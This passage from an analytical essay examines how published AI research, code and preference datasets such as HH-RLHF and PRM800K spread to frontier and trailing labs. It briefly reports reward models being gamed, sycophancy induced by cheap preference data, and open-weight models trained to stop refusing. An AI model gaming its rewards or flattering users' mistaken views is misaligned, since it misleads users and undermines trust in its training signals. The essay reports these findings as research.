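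According to Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). The next day Anthropic posted *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which describes an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. According to the paper's provenance statement, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, while writing 14 million tokens. If so, Anthropic had its own refutation ten days before OpenAI announced one.

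Anthropic gave that date after a rival had announced the same result, when it had an obvious interest in showing that its work was independent. The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not when someone found it. OpenAI's model may also have found its algorithm well before 26 October, so the ten days don't show who was first.

Training techniques may not follow this pattern. The hypothesis was a famous target, and a company knows when it has refuted it, whereas possibly nobody outside DeepSeek was looking for latent attention. The discovery also gave neither company a better way to solve real problems. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input that would fit in any computer's memory. Still, two companies with similarly capable models reached the same hard result at nearly the same time. That fits the expectation that d will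 shrink for leaders as their models do more of the research, while a follower with weaker models could wait much longer.

### What the 2.5-month estimate measures

Shlegeris's figure of 2.5 months is his estimate of how far into the future he would have to see to learn as much as he would from a job at a leading company. It is not the number the formula needs, though the two look similar. He made an overall guess after considering what insiders know about safety work, about their models' abilities and about algorithms. His guess was close to the median view of the company staff he asked, but he isn't very sure of it and would like someone to do a proper survey.

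The guess starts from the gossip he already hears, some of which sounds to him like leaks of important secrets. The university researcher with the cheaper training method probably hears much less, so she would learn more from the same job.

The figure also leaves out most of what a competitor would want, because he counted only information useful for safety. He thinks no publicly known change to network design since the first GPT model has been important for understanding alignment.

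Even an accurate average delay would hide the cases that matter most for publication. If a quarter of important facts stay private for ten months, as o1's method did, and the rest come out at once, the average delay is 2.5 months. A paper could save followers most of a year if it revealed one of the long-kept secrets, but would save them almost no time otherwise.

### Can anyone give a base rate?

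We can't yet tell how often leading labs already had the techniques others published. The evidence is good enough to classify only three of the techniques above. At least one other leader probably already had the Chinchilla laws, OpenAI already had R1's broad method, and OpenAI lacked the transformer. If these were a random sample, two out of three would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. But the sample is far from random, because people remember these techniques for their importance. The transformer also dates from a time when the leading companies published far more of what they knew.

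These cases are some evidence that *a* is high for a major training idea published since about 2022, at least for whichever leader is furthest along. They don't favor 80% over 60% or 95%, and they provide very little evidence about ordinary academic papers.

A study could answer this question much better if the companies let outside examiners search their records. Pan's list of 1,598 papers proposing general reinforcement learning methods would be a good source for the sample. Only 37 of those methods reached the shared software that Pan traced, so a random sample of 100 would include about two of them. The examiners should instead take all 37, add 100 of the others at random, and report the two groups separately.

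For each paper and each company, the examiners would determine how far the company had got with the technique by the day of publication: no trace of it, a written idea, a small test, or use in a main training run. They would have to define what counts as the same technique before they looked, or every case would end in the same argument as GRPO. Two examiners should classify each case separately. The companies could remove technical details from the results but couldn't choose the papers or withhold an embarrassing answer. If the examiners checked a hundred papers and found that a company already had half of the techniques, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points.

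The same records could help estimate d, the time a company would have waited for a technique without the paper. Nobody can observe that wait once the paper is out, but the examiners could compare the dates on which each company found techniques that nobody had published. If the second company usually followed the first by four months, four months would be a reasonable estimate of d for a leader. The examiners would have to include techniques that only one company ever found, because leaving them out would make the typical wait look too short. Gossip and job changes would speed up some of the later discoveries, but the estimate should include their effect, because they would also have spread the technique if no paper had appeared.

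A survey of former employees would be cheaper but less reliable. Researchers could ask them when they first heard of each technique at work, and include a few made-up techniques in the list. The share of people who remembered using the made-up ones would show how far to trust the other answers.

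## Ideas alone compared with code and implementation details

The university researcher can shorten the time readers need to put her method to use (*r* in the earlier formula) by posting her settings and code with the paper. If a company needs four months to build her method from the paper alone and three months with her code, the code saves it a month. Another company might save a week, or nothing.

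### Nine models like GPT-3

Ben Cottier tried to estimate such savings in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He studied GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, and eight similar models that other developers trained over roughly the next two years. Seven of the nine met his definition of "GPT-3-like", which required at least 10²³ training calculations. The other two were clearly weaker, including one from EleutherAI, a collective of mostly part-time volunteers who had set out to replicate GPT-3.

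Cottier spent about 500 hours on the project, mostly in 2022. He used public sources and consulted about 30 people, of whom about 17 had worked on large language models. He relied on judgement where records were missing. His 90% intervals are ranges he thought were 90% likely to contain the true value, not statistical margins of error. He warned that he had little hard evidence for many of his main conclusions.

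| Item | Recipient | Estimated saving | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training settings, which OpenAI published | Any team replicating such a model | 8% of total compute cost | 1–20% |
| GPT-3's training code, if OpenAI had published it | EleutherAI | 2 months | 1–6 months |
| The same code | Meta | 2 weeks | 1–6 weeks |
| A large text dataset and the code to prepare it | EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1–10 weeks |

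Cottier based the 8% on the compute needed to find good training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. Developers usually find these settings by training smaller models first. A researcher at an industry laboratory told Cottier that this search takes about 10% of a project's compute, while Cottier's own guess was 35%. He gave the researcher's answer three times the weight of his own, which produced 16%, and then halved it to 8% because other teams' published settings would have made part of the search unnecessary. For a project costing about $6 million, he estimated the saving at $440,000.

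EleutherAI copied GPT-3's settings because it couldn't afford its own search. Cottier estimates in his summary that this saved a month, but in his more detailed account he puts it at two weeks. Both figures are well within his intervals, but the difference shows how rough they are.

### Why the same code saves a weaker team more time

GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes, and the best chips for training models in 2022 had 80 gigabytes of memory, so a team had to write software that split the model across many chips, kept them busy and moved results between them quickly. Meta had experienced engineers who could do this, but EleutherAI's volunteers had to learn much of it as they went, so finished code would have saved them more work.

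The leaders had the least to gain from published code because they already had their own training software. Cottier was 90% confident that releasing code for models like GPT-3 a year or more after the original model would bring forward the leaders' later releases by no more than a month. He would expect a larger effect if the code were published quickly and contained an efficiency improvement that even the leaders lacked.

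The difference between Meta and EleutherAI is much smaller as a share of each project. EleutherAI took about 14 months from starting its code to releasing its model, so two months is 14% of the total. Meta's training log covers about 11 weeks, and two weeks is 18% of that. Part of EleutherAI's larger saving is due to its longer project.

Both teams built on Megatron-LM, free software from Nvidia for training large models. A graduate student who had reproduced GPT-2, the much smaller predecessor of GPT-3, said that with Megatron and enough money a high-school student could do the same. But Sid Black, EleutherAI's main developer on the project, told Cottier that the software was very fast but frustrating to extend.

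Code can also determine whether a team benefits from a paper at all. Suppose a small firm needs six months to build a method from a paper, but the method will be available in shared software in five. The paper alone saves the firm no time. If code released with the paper cuts the work to four months, the firm gets the method a month early. A stronger company that can build the method from the paper in two months gets it three months early, and the code might save it another two weeks.

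Today's fast followers are more like Meta than EleutherAI in this respect. DeepSeek and Moonshot employ people who write their own training software, so a paper without code would probably delay them by weeks at most. If the university researcher publishes the idea but withholds the code, she mainly slows down small firms and other universities.

### What papers leave out

Some of what a team needs is tacit knowledge, which people have learned through practice and haven't written down. The sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser in the early 1970s. He found none that had succeeded using only published accounts. The builders needed contact with someone who had already made one work.

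Papers on training models usually report the settings that worked, with less detail on the settings that failed or how to tell that a run is going wrong. Meta's log of training OPT, a model intended to match GPT-3, is unusual because it records this kind of knowledge. Meta AI said it hoped the log would help newcomers.

In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) explain that they mostly copied GPT-3's design and settings to reduce the risk of unstable training, but training was unstable anyway. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, should gradually fall during training, but OPT's sometimes shot up. The engineers would then go back to a saved copy of the model, lower the learning rate and try again.

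OPT's engineers had to learn which saved copy of the model to restart training from. OPT stored its parameters in a compact number format that can round very small values to zero. To prevent this, the software multiplied the loss by a scaling factor and adjusted that factor during training. The engineers noticed that the factor tended to collapse when the loss shot up, so they restarted from points where the factor was still at least 1. They also checked that the signals in the network's last layer would shrink after that point instead of growing without limit.

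Other attempts failed. The team switched to a simpler optimizer, but progress soon stalled and it switched back. It also left out parts of a public dataset that had made a small test model less stable. According to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, the engineers abandoned an early full-scale run and started another with a different approach. They recorded the reason for each experiment and its result, which made later decisions easier.

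Faulty machines caused further delays. In two months the team replaced more than 100 of them and had to restart training by hand at least 35 times. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the software restarted itself another 70 times or more. *OPT-175B*, a technical summary of the 114-page log, calculates that the system was doing useful training only 52–59% of the time.

Another developer could reuse some of these lessons, such as going back to an earlier copy and lowering the learning rate. Others depend on the equipment and software. BLOOM's developers used a different number format, bfloat16, which covers a much wider range of values and doesn't need the scaling factor, so Meta's rule for choosing a restart point would not have helped them. Meta trained OPT in Microsoft's cloud, and notes about replacing faulty machines there don't help a company with its own data centre. A researcher who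 had trained large models told Cottier that every company's hardware is somewhat different and that training has to be designed around it.

Small experiments can't reveal all these problems in advance. A talk about OPT at the engineering conference @Scale covered the limits of applying small-scale results to a full-size model, as well as numerical problems that appear partway through training. A team that has read the log knows which problems to watch for, but it still has to find out how its own system behaves.

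Companies can turn some of this experience into software. According to a talk on sam.onl (2026), Meta's later Llama 3 run had 419 failures in 54 days on 16,000 chips, and automation handled 99% of them. The run had about a quarter as many interruptions per chip as OPT. The chips were newer and the two counts may not cover the same faults, so better software can't explain the whole difference. But engineers no longer had to do most of the recovery by hand, and a company can share that software much more easily than its engineers' experience.

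OPT scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests. Cottier at first counted this as a successful replication, but later said he probably wouldn't if he were starting again. Practitioners had complained about the model's quality. The shortfall could be due to different training data or missing know-how, so the comparison can't isolate the value of know-how.

### Reproducing a result from partial information

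Two other cases show how close skilled outsiders can get when the original developer leaves out different things.

AlphaFold 2 is a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. After DeepMind demonstrated it in late 2020, a small academic team built a similar system called RoseTTAFold. Epoch AI explains that the academic team knew AlphaFold 2's broad design. The system used attention to compare related protein sequences, and DeepMind had trained it as a single system that went from sequences to a shape. The academic team didn't know the exact network design, loss functions or training methods.

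Within seven months, the academics had built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80.3% on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute, which may account for part of the gap. DeepMind published the missing details on 15 July 2021, the same day the academics published their paper. Another academic group used DeepMind's paper and its code for running the model to build OpenFold, which matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy in 2022. The details seem to have helped close the remaining gap, though the second group also had an extra year.

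DeepSeek disclosed much more about R1. It released the weights and described the training recipe, but kept the training data private. Scientific American reported that the reasoning training cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. Other groups could try the recipe on smaller models for far less. Within days of the release, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had spent under $30 training a small model to check its own work on number puzzles.

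Matching R1's results on hard problems took more work. *DAPO*, a March 2025 paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes applying DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, to an open model with 32 billion parameters. The team's first attempt scored 30 on AIME problems, while DeepSeek had reported 47 after training the same model with reinforcement learning. Other groups had had similar trouble, and the team suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out critical details.

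The team then made four main changes and reached 50, using half as many training steps as DeepSeek. One change was to filter out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong and replace them with more useful ones. The model learns nothing from such questions, because GRPO uses only the differences between answers to the same question. The team also published its code and data, so the next group didn't have to rediscover the fixes.

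| Original | What outsiders had | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Results and a broad description | 80.3% against 90.2%, within seven months |
| GPT-3 | A detailed paper with settings, and general training software | About 2% lower on average, after two years |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Weights and a detailed recipe | 30 against 47 at first, then 50 within two months |

More disclosure didn't always mean a faster reproduction. OpenAI had published GPT-3's settings, but OPT still took longest because training such a model cost millions of dollars and Meta didn't start its main run until late 2021. R1's recipe was cheap to try, and open base models were already available. We therefore can't use the table to estimate how many months a given detail saves. *DAPO* comes closest to isolating the value of details, since the team had the algorithm and the same starting model but still fell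 17 points short at first.

### Knowing that it works and knowing how

GPT-3 lets us roughly separate the value of knowing that something works from the value of knowing how, at least for Google and DeepMind. Both already had the engineers, data and chips to build a similar model. In Cottier's view, they lacked the insight that a much larger language model would be so useful and that the gains from scaling were so predictable.

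Cottier guessed that GPT-3's release brought forward leading developers' work on larger models by six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. That is several times his upper estimate for how much late-released code would help them. Code mattered more than ideas for EleutherAI, whose members were already convinced that GPT-3 was worth copying but didn't have enough chips or the software to use them.

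The people Cottier consulted gave mixed support for the six-month figure. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind said the company had already begun scaling up its language models, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, thought researchers had found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising. DeepMind finished training a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Cottier estimates that Google took about 18 months, mainly because it had paid less attention to scaling.

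News of GPT-3's abilities spread mainly through users' examples rather than the paper. OpenAI published the paper on 28 May 2020 without its usual blog post, and Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their later peak for more than six weeks. Searches jumped in mid-July, when early users began posting examples of the model writing working software. As with o1's reasoning, competitors could see the new ability in the product, so withholding the paper wouldn't have hidden it.

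A more efficient training method isn't visible in that way, so if the university researcher stays silent, nobody learns from her that it exists. If she announces only that she has cut training compute by a third, competitors know there is something to find but have thousands of places to look. RoseTTAFold's builders were in a better position because DeepMind's broad description had ruled out most of the alternatives. The most valuable sentence in her paper may be the one where she names the part of training to change.

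### A safety idea that spread without code

Anthropic's research on induction heads, which inspired the two capabilities papers mentioned earlier, shows how an explanation alone can influence the design of new models. If a text mentions "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", an induction head locates the earlier "Harry" and makes the word that followed it, "Potter", a more likely continuation.

H3, a network from December 2022, was designed as an alternative to attention for long texts. With attention, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. H3 uses state space models, which keep a running summary of the text, and doubling the length only slightly more than doubles the computation. Earlier state space models scaled similarly but were worse at language.

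H3's designers tested whether networks could recall which item had appeared with another earlier in a sequence. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes how they sketched a way for a small attention network to solve this task, drawing on Anthropic's account of induction heads. They then designed H3 to store and compare earlier tokens. They didn't need Anthropic's models or code, but they did have to write fast software for their own design, which they had the skills to do. The paper on Hyena, a 2023 design that built on H3, also credited research on how transformers work.

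The case study described both designs as unlikely to become the state of the art, and neither has replaced the transformer. Their descendants have done better than that forecast suggests. Mamba, released in December 2023, combined part of H3's design with a standard transformer component, and its creators tested it on an induction-head task. Nvidia has since put Mamba layers alongside attention in its open-weight Nemotron models. Hyena led to networks for reading DNA, including the Arc Institute's Evo 2. There is no public evidence that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google uses either line of work in its best language models.

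Anthropic's research probably deserves only a small share of the credit for this. Researchers were already improving state space models, and recall tests predated the work on induction heads. H3's designers could well have found the same weakness without that work, perhaps a few months later. Still, their case shows that publishing an explanation without code gives little protection when the readers are expert engineers.

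Commenters on the case study disagreed about what safety researchers should do in response. One recommended studying something specific, such as how a model represents its values, because any use of the findings would then probably help alignment. This commenter argued that studying networks in general mostly turns up ways to improve capabilities. Another replied that narrow research may miss problems nobody has thought of yet. The narrower approach makes it easier to predict who will use a result, which matters more here than whether the code is public. It is less reassuring for preference data and reward models, which other developers can use with very little expertise.

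### Can AI agents write the missing code?

If an AI agent can read a paper and write the code itself, the author's code becomes less valuable. OpenAI's *PaperBench* (April 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without looking at the authors' code. The papers' authors helped break each one down into small requirements, 8,316 in total, and clarified points that the papers left unclear.

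The best agent in the main comparison, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. On a subset of three papers, people who held or were studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours of work, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1. These experts had clarifications from the authors and still completed less than half of the work.

Another 2025 test used the open training challenge that produced the Muon optimizer. Researchers gave agents the code for one record-breaking entry and asked them to reproduce the next improvement. Some agents also received a description of the improvement or an outline of the code. The agents struggled even with detailed hints.

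AI agents did much better when they had the finished code. In *CORE-Bench*, a Princeton test from 2024, an agent receives a paper's code and has to install it, run it and answer questions about the results. At first, the best agent completed 21% of the hardest tasks. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78%, or 95% after the researchers corrected errors in the grading.

Running a program is easier than writing one, so the difference between the two tests' scores doesn't measure the value of code. But agents may have made released code more valuable for a while. An agent that can install a program and adapt it to different chips removes some of the obstacles that used to stop small teams from using other people's work, even if it can't yet rebuild the program from a paper.

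Coding agents have improved enormously since those tests, so the advantage of released code has probably shrunk. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's code would have saved EleutherAI two months and Meta two weeks. If an agent had done three-quarters of that programming, the code would have saved EleutherAI about two weeks and Meta three or four days. The weaker team would still save more time, but the difference would be much smaller.

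Agents are less able to replace the experiments behind a paper. The *DAPO* team didn't discover that something was missing until its first model scored badly, and an agent would also have to train models to find out which details mattered. That takes chips, which EleutherAI lacked even more than it lacked engineers. Withholding the university researcher's code will soon delay almost nobody if her method works as soon as someone implements it. But if it works only with settings that took her hundreds of training runs to find, those settings may be more useful to a reader than the code.

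## Preference data and reward models released by safety researchers

A coding agent can write much of the code that a paper leaves out, but it can't recover the judgements of people paid to compare answers. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have released several hundred thousand such judgements since 2020. A developer can start training on them the day they appear, so *r* in the earlier formula is close to zero. The developer's gain depends mainly on how long it would have needed to collect equally good data.

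### From pairs of answers to a score

To train a reward model on pairs of answers, a developer usually takes a language model and replaces its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number, the answer's score. The developer assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

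This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who described it in 1952. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, A has a 73% chance. Training then minimises the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −ln σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

If the person preferred A, the loss is 0.31. If the person preferred B, the loss is 1.31, and training changes the model more strongly to raise B's score relative to A's.

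*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI used this loss to train models that summarise Reddit posts. It also shows why developers penalise a model for changing too much from its starting version. When the researchers trained a model too hard to get high scores from the reward model, people liked its summaries less, although the reward model predicted that they would like them more.

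Direct preference optimization (DPO), the Stanford method mentioned earlier, uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. Suppose the starting model gives an answer probability p₀. For any reward, the best model that reinforcement learning could reach under the drift penalty gives that answer the probability

p = p₀ × e^(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

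Here β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

reward = β × ln(p ÷ p₀) + β × ln Z

Nobody can calculate Z in practice, because there are too many possible answers. But it is the same for both answers to a request, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. The developer can therefore put the language model's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry loss:

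loss = −ln σ(β × ln(p ÷ p₀) for the preferred answer − β × ln(p ÷ p₀) for the rejected answer)

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reports that its method matched or outperformed reinforcement learning with almost no tuning. Teams without reinforcement learning engineers could then use the preference data that OpenAI and Anthropic had released.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic released

OpenAI's summary dataset contains 64,832 comparisons, which took thousands of hours of paid work. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to make AI systems do what people intend, and expected the mistakes of more powerful systems to be harder to spot. They also warned that the same techniques could train a model to manipulate people. According to SourcePulse's *summarize-from-feedback by openai*, the underlying Reddit posts are licensed for reuse with credit, while the code has no explicit licence.

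Outsiders used the data to reproduce OpenAI's work. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes open models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters that wrote better summaries than the 1.3-billion-parameter model OpenAI had released.

For WebGPT, a model that answers questions by searching the web, OpenAI had people compare pairs of answers, each with references, for factual accuracy, coherence and usefulness. The public dataset has about 19,600 comparisons, and the volunteer project Open Assistant used it to train a reward model.

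Anthropic's release was larger and covered general conversation. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with language models and chose between two replies at each turn. Some asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply. They made about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, together known as HH-RLHF. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, so the judgements were noisy.

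Bai and colleagues argued that companies should share alignment data openly and keep it separate from commercial data, because they feared that safety would suffer if companies treated it as a competitive advantage. They accepted that language models could do harm, but didn't think this was a reason to withhold alignment data. Their own results make that hard to accept, because training on the data improved their larger models on almost every test. They also expected aligned models to be easier to use and deploy, and a competitor could gain the same benefits by training on the released data.

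The researchers who released the preference data acknowledged that someone could reverse the preferences to train a harmful model. OpenAI had once done this by accident when a bug reversed the sign of the reward, and GPT-2 learned to write negative text.

*HelpSteer2*, a paper from Nvidia by Wang, Dong and colleagues, describes HH-RLHF as permissively licensed. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) used about 170,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF to build reward models from a small version of Meta's Llama 2.

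*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes PRM800K, a dataset OpenAI released in 2023. People marked each step of a model's solutions to maths problems as positive, negative or neutral. After filtering, the dataset contained about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The software directory Ecosyste.ms lists PRM800K under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use.

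A reward model trained on these labels estimates the chance that each step is right, then multiplies those chances to score the solution. A solution with steps at 90%, 95% and 50% scores 43%. OpenAI used its reward model to choose among many solutions to each problem, and the model picked a correct one for 78% of problems. On questions from recent science and maths exams, the figure was 73%, compared with 64% for a reward model trained only on final answers.

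Lightman and colleagues argued that this method is safer because it rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas a model trained on final answers may learn to reach them by bad reasoning. They released the labels to remove a "significant barrier to entry" for alignment research. But they also said it had a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer approach performed better, and anyone who wanted a model good at maths could use the method. *OpenR* (2024), for example, describes an open system for improving reasoning, with a reward model trained on PRM800K and two other datasets.

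### What Meta took for Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open-weight models, lists the comparisons available for training its reward models:

| Source | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 122,387 | 4.2% |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 43,966 | 1.5% |
| OpenAI, summaries | 176,625 | 6.0% |
| OpenAI, WebGPT | 13,333 | 0.5% |
| Other public sets | 1,146,501 | 39.3% |
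| Meta's own collection | 1,418,091 | 48.5% |

The rows add up to 2,920,903, slightly more than the total Meta reported. Meta's count of OpenAI's summary comparisons is well above 64,832, perhaps because OpenAI also released the comparisons it used for evaluation. Most of the other public data came from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites.

Anthropic and OpenAI supplied about 12% of the comparisons but only about 6% of the tokens, because Meta's own conversations were much longer.

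Meta began training its reward models on the public preference datasets while it collected its own data. It later kept those datasets in the training mixture because they did no visible harm and might help the reward models score unfamiliar answers. The training data for its safety reward model included all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons.

Without the public sets, Meta would have had to wait for its own first batches of data, which arrived weekly. The delay would probably have been only a few weeks, since a company that could collect 1.4 million comparisons could have collected another 356,000. The loss in accuracy would probably have been small too. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the data improved a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. If the same were true for Meta, adding Anthropic's and OpenAI's comparisons to its own would have improved accuracy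 by less than half a point. By the same rule, a small team with 8,000 comparisons would gain about 3.3 points by downloading another 56,000.

Public data was also a poor substitute for Meta's own. Open Assistant's reward model agreed with people on 68% of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons but only 54% of Meta's, where guessing would score 50%. Meta's helpfulness model scored 63% on Meta's comparisons, but it was also much larger, so the data can't explain the whole difference. Still, old data can be expected to work badly because, according to *Llama 2*, a reward model quickly becomes less accurate when the answers it scores stop resembling those it learned from. Meta therefore collected new comparisons from each version of its model.

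Meta released Llama 2's weights but not its reward models or its 1.4 million preference comparisons. Smaller teams could build on Llama 2, but they needed preference data from elsewhere.

### AI judges replace human comparisons

Meta also had GPT-4 choose the better answer in Meta's helpfulness comparisons. Without training for this task, GPT-4 matched people's choices 59% of the time, more often than the public reward models did. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic had already replaced human harmlessness labels with a model's judgements.

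Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 as a judge on a much larger scale in *UltraFeedback*. They considered the lack of preference data the main obstacle to training open models this way. For each of 63,967 requests, they collected four answers from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 then scored the answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, which produced about 340,000 comparisons.

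Cui and colleagues also tested how much the older human data added. They trained one reward model only on UltraFeedback, and another on UltraFeedback plus OpenAI's summary data, Anthropic's helpfulness data and a Stanford set based on Reddit votes. The human data raised accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons from 66.7% to 71.0%, and on OpenAI's summaries from 66.8% to 74.0%. On WebGPT, which neither model had trained on, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%. By late 2023, the human sets mainly helped a reward model predict judgements like those they contained.

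The human data still had a legal advantage. Wang and colleagues point out that providers of models such as GPT-4 restrict commercial use of preference data made with those models. They also thought that older permissively licensed sets, including HH-RLHF, needed updating as models improved.

Open models have since moved further from the original releases. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes "delta learning", which pairs an answer from a stronger model with a worse one from a weaker model. The stronger answer needn't be excellent, because the model being trained learns from the difference between the two. The institute used these pairs to improve reasoning as well as to match human values.

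*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists the 260,000 preference pairs used to train a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Of these, 125,000 were delta-learning pairs, with a preferred answer from an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters and a rejected answer from one with 0.6 billion. A GPT model judged another 125,000, and the other 10,000 were longer conversations. After DPO, the model agreed with users' mistaken or unsupported views more than twice as often as before. It did so less when trained only on the GPT-judged pairs than when trained only on the delta-learning pairs. Cheap preference data can thus unintentionally make a model more sycophantic.

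Many developers now download a finished reward model instead. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. People checked a small part of the data, and language models used those checks as examples to relabel or filter the rest. The Chinese developer Skywork AI then trained eight reward models on 26 million of the comparisons, using only the Bradley–Terry loss. One with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for an earlier open model with 70 billion parameters, so careful filtering of public data apparently made up for the difference in size.

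Developers use public rankings to help choose among these models. RewardBench, which *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) calls the first comprehensive benchmark for reward models, covers chat, reasoning and safety. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of its top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data. They also found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 often did not improve results on other tests.

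*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench, and models score about 20 points lower on it. On most questions, the reward model must pick the best of four answers. Safety is one of the six subjects. Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026).

Automatic methods have also replaced much of the human work behind PRM800K. *MM-PRM* (2025) explains that a program can judge a step by having a model finish the solution many times from that point. If most attempts reach the right answer, the step was probably sound. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) still describes human labels as reliable, and notes that the automatic method gives developers little control over which errors their data contains. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) instead gets its labels from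 a network that sends each token to a few of its many specialised parts. The method scores each step by how confidently the network chooses those parts.

### Who gained, and was it worth it?

A company gains nothing directly by releasing its own data, but other leaders can benefit. Bai and colleagues said that OpenAI's summary data had helped Anthropic's work. A company can also gain indirectly from its own release. Stanford researchers tested DPO on comparisons from both companies, and OpenAI later offered the method to its customers. But most documented users of the data were academics, volunteers and trailing developers.

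How much a group saved by using Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset depended on how fast it could have collected the data itself. Anthropic's final batch of 22,000 comparisons took about five weeks, and at that rate the full dataset would take about 37 weeks. If each comparison took two minutes and workers earned $25 an hour, the labour would cost around $135,000. A small university group might never have raised the money or found enough good workers. Meta could have hired more people and finished much sooner.

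The benefit was also short-lived. UltraFeedback appeared about 18 months after HH-RLHF, and from then on developers could get most of what they needed from an AI judge. HH-RLHF therefore probably saved a well-funded follower weeks of work in 2022 or 2023, and would save it almost none today. Reward models built from public data may still save some work, but a follower with a strong model of its own can produce similar judgements.

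The safety benefit came mainly from the harmlessness comparisons. Anthropic found that models trained on both halves of its data were much less harmful than models trained only to be helpful. Meta used the harmlessness half, so the release probably contributed something to Llama 2's refusals, though most of them may have come from Meta's own safety data. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing, so refusals protect ordinary users and deter casual misuse better than they stop a determined attacker.

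A developer can also use only the helpfulness half of the data. Cui and colleagues did this for their main reward model, and none of the four scores GPT-4 gave for UltraFeedback measured harmlessness. Leaving out harmlessness can make a reward model favor harmful answers. Meta tested SteamSHP, a public reward model built to predict which answer people would find more helpful, and it agreed with people on only 34% of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. Bai and colleagues had warned that models trained only to be helpful become easier to misuse, yet Anthropic released the helpfulness data first and promised to release the harmlessness data later.

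Releasing HH-RLHF still looks like a good decision. It gave well-funded followers little they couldn't have bought, but it gave academics material for safety research, and at least one large developer used the harmlessness data. Releasing only the helpfulness half would have been much harder to justify on safety grounds.

PRM800K is a harder case because it teaches models to solve maths problems, not to refuse harmful requests. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) treats training on step labels as a capability improvement, worth about 8% over training on final answers. But followers didn't need step labels to build their first reasoning models, since DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards that a program could check. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that a model trained to judge steps can itself be gamed, a problem that automatic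 checks had reduced for final answers. OpenAI released the labels in May 2023 but kept secret the reinforcement learning behind o1, which would have helped followers far more.

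## How compute divides the gains from published methods

Suppose a leader and a follower both start using the university researcher's method on the same day. In her experiments it cut training compute by a third, but she could afford to train only small models. In a model a thousand times larger, the method might also save a third, or much more, or nothing. Which developer gains more depends partly on how the savings change with model size.

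A method can cut compute by the same factor at every scale, which is a fixed saving, or by a factor that rises or falls as training runs grow, which is a scale-dependent saving. For example, if the leader has ten times the follower's compute, a fixed saving could double both developers' effective compute, while a scale-dependent saving could double the follower's and multiply the leader's by five.

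| | Follower | Leader | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Fixed saving | 20 | 200 | 10 |
| Saving that grows with scale | 20 | 500 | 25 |

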